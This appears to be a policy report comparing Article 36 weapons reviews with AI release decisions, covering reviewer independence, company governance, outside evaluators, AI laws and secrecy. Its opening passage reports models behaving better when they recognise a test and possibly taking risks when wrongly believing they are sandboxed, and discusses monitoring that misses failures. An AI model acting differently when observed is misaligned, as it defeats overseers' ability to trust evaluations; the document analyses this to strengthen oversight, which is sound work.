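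Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, so a reviewer should not count the whole drop in attacks as an improvement in safety.

A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse than it otherwise would. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model in that position might take risks that it would avoid if it knew real people could be affected. Because a model's behavior in tests can be better or worse than in real use, a reviewer can't correct for the difference by assuming that real use will be somewhat worse.

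Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work, as OpenAI did with its simulated Codex tasks. They can also collect evidence from limited real use, where there is no test to recognise. The Institute for Security and Technology favours relying less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment and live monitoring for control. At a release gate, the reviewer could see records of monitored internal use before deciding on a public release.

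Internal use can provide many more trials than a test programme. Three million uses with no detected failures would lower the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in a million, or ten failures a day at 10 million daily uses. This assumes that public use resembles internal use and that monitoring catches every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 20 a day, and if it catches one in ten, the limit rises to 100.

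## Who conducts the review and whether the decision binds

In weapons law, the person who weighs the evidence and records a decision works for the state that wants the weapon or was appointed by it, so every Article 36 review is self-certification by a state. But governments differ widely in how far they separate the reviewer from the project.

Article 36 leaves states free to choose who conducts the review. Buchan accepts a standing committee, a temporary one, a single official or even a battlefield commander advised by a lawyer. The reviewer must know all the international law that binds the state and understand the weapon well enough to apply that law to it. Buchan doubts that commanders could do this for many AI systems, because they may lack the technical knowledge and have no practical way to reach people who have it.

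### Nine national reviewing authorities

The table gives the arrangements that Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded in 2017.

| State | Reviewer and place in government | Members | Legal force | Appeal or override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Delegation with the status of a public authority, outside the government itself | Lawyers and technical, medical and military experts, chosen by the government | Advisory | The agency that requested the review can appeal to the government |
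| Netherlands | Commission in the defence ministry | Chief of Defence (chair) and the heads of legal affairs, policy, equipment and medical care | Binding on all the forces once the minister adopts the advice | No formal appeal, but the commission can revisit its advice |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | One official, who consults experts | Binding | None |
| Belgium | Commission that reports to the Chief of Defence | Six ministry staff, including lawyers, a technology adviser and a doctor | Advisory | The Chief of Defence can depart from the advice but usually follows it |
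| Norway | Committee under the Chief of Defence | A ministry legal section (head), the joint headquarters, and the staff college, logistics and research bodies | Advisory | The minister, the government or the Chief of Defence can set the advice aside |
| Germany | Steering group under the ministry's legal directorate | Representatives of the relevant directorates | Binding unless overruled | Overruling is possible, but the survey does not name who can do it |
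| Switzerland | Law of armed conflict section in the ministry | The section's staff, who may consult experts | No final purchase without a positive finding | No procedure described |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry think tank | Lawyers from the navy, army and air force | Formal legal advice | No appeal described, but a second lawyer checks each review |
| United States | Lawyers in each military service | Authorised attorneys | Legal opinion, needed before purchase | No general procedure described |

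Sweden's delegation is the most independent of these bodies, but it cannot block a weapon, and an agency that dislikes the result of a review can take the matter to the government. The delegation handles two or three reviews a year. Its technical experts come from the defence procurement and research agencies, whose projects it reviews, so a member may have to judge a colleague's work.

In New Zealand, by contrast, one legal director can prevent the armed forces from developing, buying or introducing a weapon, and nobody can appeal the decision. But the director's authority comes from orders issued by the Chief of Defence Force, who could presumably change them. A single reviewer is also easier to pressure than a committee, though it is always clear who made the decision.

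In the Dutch system, a working group investigates, the commission advises and the minister decides, so a politician has to answer for the decision. The working group includes the navy, army and air force, which ask for new weapons. Both bodies work by consensus, so a service could hold out for weaker conditions, and a lawyer or doctor could hold out for stricter ones.

Belgium's commission also normally needs unanimity. When its members disagree, the advice sets out each opinion, and the head of the legal department adds a personal view before it goes to the Chief of Defence. An AI company could do the same with very little effort, and an executive who approved a model over a reviewer's written objection could not later claim to have heard no warning.

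Norway's committee deals mainly with particularly difficult questions and can take one up without a request. The military organisation remains responsible for ordinary cases. In Germany, the steering group's finding covers only the law. A favourable finding does not oblige the ministry to buy the weapon, because political, military and financial considerations still count. Passing a release gate should likewise permit a launch without creating an expectation of one.

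The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (about 2016) explains how the UK keeps reviewers separate from weapons projects. The lawyers serve three-year postings outside the navy, army and air force chains of command, and the senior post rotates among the three services. An admiral therefore cannot order a lawyer to approve a naval missile, although a navy lawyer presumably returns to the navy after the posting. Two lawyers sign the final version of each review, and footnotes list the documents behind the advice, so a later reader can check what the reviewers knew.

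No published figures show which arrangement catches the most unlawful weapons. Whether a decision is legally binding may matter less than it seems, since Norway's advisory findings carry significant weight in practice and Belgium's usually prevail. A reviewer who can make binding decisions but depends on the goodwill of the person who wants the weapon could easily have less influence than these advisory reviewers.

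### Changes to the American reviewers

The U.S. Army has replaced the 1979 regulation that Boulanin and Verbruggen cited. Under its *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), submissions go to the National Security Law Division, in the office of the Army's top uniformed lawyer, or to another office that lawyer designates. The regulation expressly includes cyber weapons.

A 2011 U.S. Air Force instruction divided the work differently. Uniformed lawyers reviewed most weapons, but the general counsel reviewed those in special access programmes, which have extra secrecy rules. The general counsel of each service is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The president also chooses the top uniformed lawyers, but a board of officers must recommend them, and the law forbids the department to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, as Defense One's *Hegseth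 orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) explains. JAGs, or judge advocates, are American military lawyers.

The law that shields military lawyers' advice from interference did not prevent Hegseth from firing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force early in 2025. He called them "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to divide legal work more clearly between the two groups. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), issued under the defence department's new name, recommends giving the law of armed conflict to the military lawyers, and acquisition and procurement law to the general counsels. The memo does not mention weapons reviews, which fall into both areas because the reviewing lawyer applies the law of armed conflict to a purchase. Which group handles them is important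 because each group's opinions in its own area would be "dispositive", meaning that they settle the question.

The memo partly supports leaving the reviews where they are. It tells the services to preserve the military lawyers' statutory independence and lets them keep any subject assigned to them by regulation, as weapons reviews are in the Army. But a service can rewrite its regulations. A defence legal insider told Defense One that the memo's purpose was probably to move more decisions to political appointees. Aaron Brynildson, a former military lawyer who now teaches law, agreed with Hegseth that the two groups needed clearer responsibilities.

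The services had 45 days to report and six months to make any changes, which took them to 11 September. Just Security's *Armed Forces Need Military Justice Review Panel* noted that the reporting deadline had passed without published results. In May Hegseth announced a second, wider review of the military legal system, led by the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews. Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) reported that Hegseth had disbanded an independent panel of 13 military justice experts the year before. The panel had reported to Congress. There is no public sign so far that responsibility for weapons reviews has moved.

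Some Army lawyers want to move the reviewer closer to the fighting for a different reason. McKee and Colclough, writing for the Lieber Institute, call the Army's central office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with the pace of change seen in Ukraine. They suggest that legal advisers in military units carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval higher up, and that regional commands handle some categories themselves. This would save time but also place the reviewer beside a commander who urgently wants the weapon.

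### The buyer's own finding

A state that buys a weapon has to decide for itself whether the weapon is lawful. Britain reviews equipment even when another state has already reviewed and fielded it, because states have different legal obligations and interpret shared ones differently. In the United States, military lawyers often share reviews across services, but a service that buys a weapon still needs its own review, even if another service has approved the same system. Although the same law applies to both services, a separate review is useful because the second may use the weapon differently.

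Dutch practice is looser, since the commission may accept a trusted foreign government's assessment as an assurance. This is in slight tension with Buchan's view that a state may not simply rely on another state's review. But the Dutch minister still makes the decision, and in practice most states seem to use others' evidence freely as long as they reach the conclusion themselves.

Suppose a tax authority wants to use a frontier model to draft letters to taxpayers. The developer's system card may report how often the model makes false statements in general, but it is very unlikely to cover that country's rules on inheritance tax. Under the weapons rule, the authority could use the card as evidence but would have to write its own finding. In it, the authority would name the model version and the permitted use, separate the developer's evidence from its own tests, set any conditions and identify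 the official who accepted the result.

The tests can be simple. The authority could give the model 300 old enquiries whose correct answers are already known. If every draft is right, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. At 50,000 letters a year, up to 500 wrong letters could still go out, so the official might require staff to check any letter that states an amount owed. Another agency could reuse the test results, but it would need a separate finding for its own letters.

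The rule would be harder on private firms than on defence ministries. A ministry can demand documents during a purchase, and British reviewers require all relevant information, including trial results, as soon as it exists. A company with twenty employees gets only the public system card and the standard contract, so it would be unreasonable to expect the same finding from both. For ordinary office work, a page recording the intended use and a few checks might be enough, but a firm that lets a model give medical advice or move money should run serious tests. Small firms could also pay a trade body to test a model on common tasks, and then each decide whether the results fit their own use.

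Such findings, like the bank's review of Heron, would cover only the buyer's own use and could not replace the developer's review. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a narrower duty for buyers, asking governments to require the organisations that host, deploy and use models, as well as the developers, to secure the systems they control.

### Who decides inside the companies

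At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a say only in special cases. In a 2023 statement quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said the Trust had five members with no financial interest in Anthropic and could choose and remove some of the directors, a share that was due to grow to a majority.

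The Trust therefore has only indirect influence over an ordinary release. It could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take far longer than a launch. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but such a channel is less useful when the complaint concerns a decision the officer helped make.

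Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Norway's system is similar, in that senior people can set aside the review committee's advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules and includes a section on responsibility for managing risk. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the 2025 framework the foundation of its approach.

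These arrangements may soon change. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the earlier framework. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders would be less likely to get such conflicting accounts of whether the Dutch commission still existed, because a ministerial decision established it.

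Google DeepMind does not name its deciding body, so an outsider cannot tell who could overrule that body. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve company policies it surveyed, including Google DeepMind's, but this is a weak test because a policy can pass it without naming anyone.

### What outside evaluators may do

Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its risk reports. For models that could automate AI research, it plans a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". METR has already used internal data to assess the speed of Anthropic's AI research. An external reviewer can criticise the company's reasoning, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

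On 16 November 2026, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The evaluators work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk to its employees. The assessment protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

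Placing outside evaluators inside the company could solve much of their access problem. They could ask an engineer why a test is missing, which is hard to do from a system card. But evaluators who share an office with a product team may start to feel its deadline pressure, and some may hope for a job there. Disclosure and cooling-off periods address the job incentive better than the deadline pressure. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership still decides on the release.

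Another weakness is the small supply of evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations have the skills to do so. An evaluator that offends one company might worry about losing access to others. Companies also need credible evaluators, which gives evaluators some leverage, but a company can postpone an assessment more easily than an evaluator can examine a model without permission.

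### The Illinois audits

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law with such a requirement.

A yearly audit is too infrequent to serve as a release gate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an annual auditor could easily arrive after both. The auditor could still compare a year of decisions, which a tester with three weeks and one model cannot do. An audit could check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether it finished them before each launch, and how often executives rejected the reviewers' advice. If reviewers objected to four releases and the company went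 ahead with all four, the pattern would be worth knowing even if each decision looked reasonable alone.

A company with weak thresholds could do well in an audit that only checks whether it followed its own framework. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies normally do for financial audits, the auditors will also have a reason to please them. Longer appointments, or having a public body assign the auditor, would reduce this pressure.

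### Inside or outside

An inside reviewer can influence a system while it is still easy to change. British reviewers stay in constant contact with procurement teams so they can raise a legal problem before the ministry wastes money on a design. At an AI company, only insiders can follow a training run from day to day, and they know which tests the engineers tried and abandoned. An outsider who receives a nearly finished model has to take much of this on trust.

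Reviewers who work for the developer have a stake in the launch. Their employer needs the revenue, they may own shares, and the people waiting for approval are their colleagues. Even a conscientious reviewer may come to share the company's optimism. Hegseth's dismissals also show that whoever controls a reviewer's job can remove a reviewer who objects too often.

In its own policy, Anthropic says it expects its recommendations for the industry to work best if third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It argues, reasonably, that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a sound risk assessment. The company also has an interest in this arrangement, because an outside judge would bind its competitors too.

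Outside reviewers are not always neutral. An evaluator may depend on the developer for access, and a government may want the model for its own forces, even if it can block a release. An outside reviewer with little expertise can also be worse than a biased inside one, because the developer can choose what to explain. Sweden reduces the risk from lack of expertise by putting technical experts on its delegation, though this makes the delegation somewhat less independent of the agencies.

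Inside reviewers should probably lead early in a model's life, before and during training, when there is little to hand to an outsider and the design is easiest to change. They need some protection to do this. Under Hegseth's memo, senior lawyers oversee and appraise other lawyers, and a company could likewise bar product managers from appraising safety reviewers. Fixed terms, like those of the British postings, and a right to take objections directly to the board would also help.

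The case for an outside finding is much stronger before wide internal use and again before public release, because commercial pressure is greatest then and there is a complete model to examine. The outsider would not always need a veto. Under a version of the Belgian rule, the company could overrule the finding, but a named executive would have to explain why in writing and send the outsider's objection to the board with the decision. If the executive turns out to be wrong about publishing the weights of a highly capable model, however, the company cannot take them back. A binding outside decision before publication, with the kind of authority New Zealand gives its legal director, therefore seems worth the delay.

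## Whether reviews happen and who enforces them

A reviewer's veto achieves little if no review takes place. Most states that have accepted Article 36 have never shown that they review weapons, and no international body checks whether they do.

### How many states review weapons

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. In a 2016 briefing, Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the provision, put the number that conduct reviews below 30. Buchan cites a 2019 article whose author knew of fewer than 20, and Jevglevskaja gives a figure of about 20. All three are rough estimates of what is publicly known, so the lower figures do not prove a decline. Nobody appears to have published a fuller count since.

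The share of parties known to comply is even smaller, because the United States and Israel review weapons but are not parties. If the 2019 figure includes both countries, at most 17 of the 174 parties are known to comply, or just under 10 per cent.

Some of the others may have done nothing wrong. Costa Rica has no army, and some governments may consult a lawyer about each purchase without telling anyone. But the duty covers any weapon new to the buyer, so almost any country that equips its forces will eventually face it. Buchan also quotes the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, according to which Article 36 implies a duty to set up internal procedures. On that reading, a party without a procedure is already in breach. Non-compliance is probably widespread, but its extent is unknown.

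The campaign group points out that there is no international oversight of the duty and no agreed standard for a review, only ICRC guidance. States do not have to publish their reviews or disclose that one took place, so another state could protest about a missing review only if it found out that none had been done.

The group also knew of no evidence that national reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. Some successes would leave no public trace, such as when a Dutch service withdraws a request after an early warning. An outsider cannot tell such a success from a review that never happened.

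Australia has tried to improve matters by convening expert meetings on reviews of autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Government experts at the Geneva meeting described how their own countries conduct reviews. Such meetings can help states that want to do reviews well, but they put little pressure on other states.

### Whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol

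The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 would bind them only if it were also customary law. A customary rule needs widespread and consistent practice by states, and a belief among them that the law requires it.

To establish the full duty, states would have to review weapons almost uniformly, from the earliest stage of acquisition, and do so because they thought the law obliged them to. Jevglevskaja found neither the practice nor the belief. Jevglevskaja also concluded that state practice did not support a narrower rule requiring review only before a weapon is fielded.

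Buchan sets out the opposing argument that very wide membership of a treaty can itself be evidence of custom. International courts have sometimes taken this approach because, when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose conduct could show that a separate customary rule exists. The argument is stronger if successive treaties contain the same rule. Its supporters can cite the St Petersburg Declaration as well as the Protocol, but the Declaration is weak support because it did not require states to review their own weapons.

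Buchan also sees two problems with the argument. The first is that many parties to the treaty probably do not comply. The second is that the conduct of states outside the treaty should carry particular weight, but Israel and the United States are the only such states known to conduct reviews, and neither calls them a customary obligation.

Jevglevskaja has the stronger case on custom, since nine in ten parties are not known to follow the rule, which makes it hard to show uniform practice. Buchan could still be right that Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires a review before fielding. That duty would come from interpreting a treaty that the United States and Israel have joined, so it would not need separate customary practice. But the scarcity of reviews makes it harder to argue that states have understood Article 1 this way.

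### The case against relying on national reviews

The campaign group wrote its briefing for talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Several states had suggested at the 2015 talks that better national reviews and more sharing of procedures could address concerns about these weapons. One state described Article 36 as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing".

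The group's main objection is that only the states considering an autonomous weapon would review it. Other countries would have no formal way to object, even though the weapon could change how all of them fight. International law also has no clear rule on how much human control a weapon needs, so two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The group expects the more permissive reading to spread, because each approval sets a precedent for the next.

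It adds that reviews examine one weapon at a time, often after a government has decided to develop or buy it. Small teams of mainly lawyers would then have to decide how far machines should control the use of force. The group thinks governments should make this decision together and be politically accountable for it.

Reviews would still be necessary under a treaty, because someone would have to check each weapon against it. The group accepts this and says that clear international rules would make reviews more consistent. Its disagreement with the states that favour national reviews is therefore partly about whether a treaty or better reviews should come first. It fears that years spent improving reviews would delay an agreement while development continued.

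The group was also working with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic on what weapons reviewers could learn from the regulation of medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. In their early findings, they favoured independent bodies to enforce compliance, automatic further review when new evidence of harm appears, and clear political accountability for the result. Since specialists in weapons reviews were themselves looking to civilian regulators for ideas on enforcement, an AI release gate could borrow from those regulators directly.

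### The UN talks of 2026

The Convention's expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), listed legal reviews among what states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations. It used the wording of Article 36 and also called for a review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

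Delegates argued over this passage in the final week of talks. Ukraine called weapons reviews "an emerging standard of international law", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It said that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties to it have none, and hoped the new text would help the standard develop. Britain wanted the wording on new weapons to stay closer to existing law and thought the most valuable part was states voluntarily sharing their practices. It also preferred the term "material", which is more familiar to reviewers, for changes that would require a new review.

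According to a United Nations transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair reworded the legal-review paragraph to reflect states' differing obligations and removed another paragraph on manufacturing. In the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The deleted paragraph had come closest to stating what must happen when a weapon fails its review.

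The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A United Nations transcript shows that earlier that day Türkiye listed the legal-review paragraph, by then number 37, among those that used the word "must". Türkiye agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It did not accept that the paragraph reflected settled customary law, or that anything in the report required states to share source code or training data. "Must" is firmer than the "should" used in December, but on Türkiye's reading it creates no new duty for states outside the Protocol.

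The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may have more effect on reviews. It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) illustrates the difference with a military weather station. A missile battery may use the station's data but can fire without it, so the older wording would have left the station out. Sari thinks that under the new wording, equipment that only might feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting could arguably need an Article 36 review.

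The chair denied that the new wording changed the meaning. He also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do rather than on its intended purpose. AI companies' capability thresholds work similarly. A broad reading of the definition would extend the duty to review weapons to many more sensors and computer networks, while most parties are not known to review even their missiles.

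In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to keep the draft's requirements for realistic testing and adequately predictable targeting. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These rules would make a reviewer's work much easier, because it is simpler to determine whether a weapon targets people than whether its effects will be lawful in every likely setting.

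Reactions to the September report were mixed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it an incomplete record of the progress but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. At a preparatory meeting later that month, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

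The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the states opposed, and the Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. A civil society coalition had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The conference gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

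The conference therefore did not create a new duty to review weapons or a body to check existing reviews. Article 36 still binds parties to the Protocol, while other states follow whatever policies they choose. This is unlikely to change before the end of 2028.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

AI companies' safety frameworks also began as promises that no outside body enforced. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

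Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also doubted that a single company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Governments make a similar argument against giving up a weapon their rivals keep.

The argument has some force, since a company that stops may lose both its influence and the revenue that pays for its safety research. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and it will rarely hold in those cases if competition is a sufficient reason to abandon it.

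On 18 November 2026, critics published a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

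A statement like this can embarrass a company that is about to go public, but it cannot stop a training run. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced its delay to pretraining and its pause on general releases, but there is no evidence that the critics prompted either. Because Anthropic paused without a standing commitment, it can resume whenever it likes.

### What the AI laws can punish

California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment, and it allows companies to make such changes without anyone's permission. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

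| Law | Main duties for large developers | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
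| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; keep the model secure; document it | Without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties against a large developer for missing documents and for breaking its own framework. For example, the state could sue a company that released a model above some threshold after promising not to. The law would not stop the release, though, and the company could avoid the penalty by rewriting its promise first.

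The penalties are also small. The law's heavier duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue for a company at that threshold. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it equals about 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety promises might cost it more than the fine. Even so, a large developer with a profitable launch ahead could treat $1 million as a minor expense.

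New York came closer to creating a release gate. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban but kept duties to publish and report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for the developers the law covers. The annual audits in Illinois will not delay individual releases either.

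The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. A company with €20 billion in turnover that refused could be fined up to €600 million. These powers began to apply only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that has met its own duties can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, and the Commission can intervene afterwards if it finds a problem. Intervention after release may be soon enough for a model that helps with fraud, since the company can shut off access and limit further losses, but it would be too late if the model had already helped someone build a biological weapon.

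### The American withdrawal order

The United States has no general law that requires government approval of a frontier model, but its government has taken models off the market. The executive order of June 2026 proposed that developers voluntarily give the government early access to models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that may go to foreign countries and users, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

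Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, which seems right as a description of the incentives. A developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's best models will think carefully before refusing a request for early access, even if the order calls the framework voluntary.

In an ordinary licensing system, applicants also know what they have to prove, who will decide, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. Little of this is public for the order's framework. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what standard a model has to meet, or whether officials apply the same one to every company.

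Reviewers under Article 36 have published rules to apply, but most parties face no consequence if they never appoint a reviewer. The Commerce Department, by contrast, could impose a serious consequence within days, but without a public test it could as easily punish a company that had displeased the government as one with a dangerous model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year makes that concern hard to dismiss. Requiring the department to give written reasons, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would reduce the risk while still letting it act fast.

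Export controls could end access in June because Anthropic had not published the models' weights. Neither the Commerce Department nor the European Commission could recall weights after publication, so only a decision made before publication would be effective. None of these laws requires a developer to obtain such a decision.

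## Secrecy and what can be disclosed

A government or company that makes its decisions carefully may be unable to show outsiders that it did. It can disclose any of four things about a review without disclosing the others: that it took place, how the reviewers worked, what they concluded, and the evidence they used. Britain has published an account of its review procedure without naming any weapon it has reviewed. A ministry could also announce that a new drone had passed its review but keep the test results secret.

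### What governments disclose about weapons reviews

The procedure is usually the least secret part of a weapons review. All nine governments that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed described theirs for publication, and the Pentagon publishes the criteria it uses at both stages of approving autonomous weapons. Access to the records of individual reviews varies much more.

| State | Who can see the records |
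|---|---|
| United States | Mainly the office that produced them, because the records are classified. Government lawyers often share reviews across the services, and a country that buys the weapon may receive some information |
| Belgium | Officials who need to know, although the records are not classified |
| Netherlands | Government employees who need to know |
| Germany | Depends on the case, under national law |
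| Sweden | Anyone may request the record of decisions and any unclassified documents |
| New Zealand | Officials, and possibly the public under the Official Information Act of 1982 |

Sweden is the most open of these countries. A researcher could request each of the two or three decisions it makes a year, though the test results behind a decision may well be classified. New Zealand had kept an internal record of reviews for less than ten years when it answered the survey in 2017, so a request might turn up little about older weapons. In Norway, papers sent to the ministry for approval of a purchase must show that someone has assessed the legal position, so the minister, but not the public, knows that a review took place.

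The UK Ministry of Defence gives a fairly detailed account of its review procedure. Reviews normally take place when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular item, and when the item enters service. If the lawyers decide that an item such as a tactical radio needs no review, they record the decision in a "non-review". Outsiders can't tell from this account whether the lawyers reviewed a particular missile.

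The ministry's reason is that reviews contain classified material about how weapons perform and how forces use them. This is a serious concern, because if a review found that an armed driverless vehicle was unreliable on unstable ground in bad weather, an enemy who read it would know when to attack. Dutch and American officials also want to protect manufacturers' commercial information.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from distinguishing a rigorous review from a nominal one. A lawyer may question the engineers for months or sign a form in an afternoon, and either way the result is a secret file and an approval. Ministries therefore get no credit for careful reviews and have little reason to improve careless ones.

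### What states learned from one another

Governments have tried to reduce this problem by describing their procedures to one another. In autumn 2015, Britain held what it called the first international forum on weapons reviews. Fourteen states took part. Some sessions were for the states alone, and others were open to selected academics, procurement staff and arms companies.

The Australian expert meetings of 2023 to 2025 went further by leaving a public record. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national presentations in Geneva, including the parts on military AI. It also summarises work by the ICRC, academics and campaigners to support national reviews. A state setting up its first review process can now learn from several working examples rather than only from the text of Article 36.

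The meetings dealt with how states conduct reviews, and participation was voluntary. A government could describe its procedure well in Geneva but follow it badly at home. To detect this, outsiders would need to see at least some of the reviews' conclusions and evidence, which sharing procedures does not provide. There is also no public sign that the meetings led any state without reviews to begin them.

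### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish much more about individual decisions than armies do. A safety framework sets out the procedure, and a system card shows that a review took place and gives its conclusion and part of the evidence. The GPT-6 Astra card runs to more than 70 pages, and no defence ministry publishes anything like it for each new missile.

The developer still chooses which evidence to publish. A system card may give a failure rate without the number of trials, or leave out a test that the engineers abandoned. Internal use is harder to see, because a company can use a model for months before publishing a system card.

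California's SB 53 sets a minimum for disclosure by requiring a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

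The law exempts from California's public records law the incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks that companies send to the state. Californians therefore have no right to a developer's report about a model it uses only internally, whereas a Swedish citizen can ask for the record of a decision on a weapon.

Governments that test models can be more secretive than the companies that make them. The United States publishes the questions its lawyers have to answer when they review a weapon. The Trump administration has refused to release the equivalent for its early-access framework for AI models, so even with a list of the models that had passed, readers would not know what passing required.

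### METR inside Anthropic

Companies increasingly let outside evaluators see information they will not publish. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It said it would therefore give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

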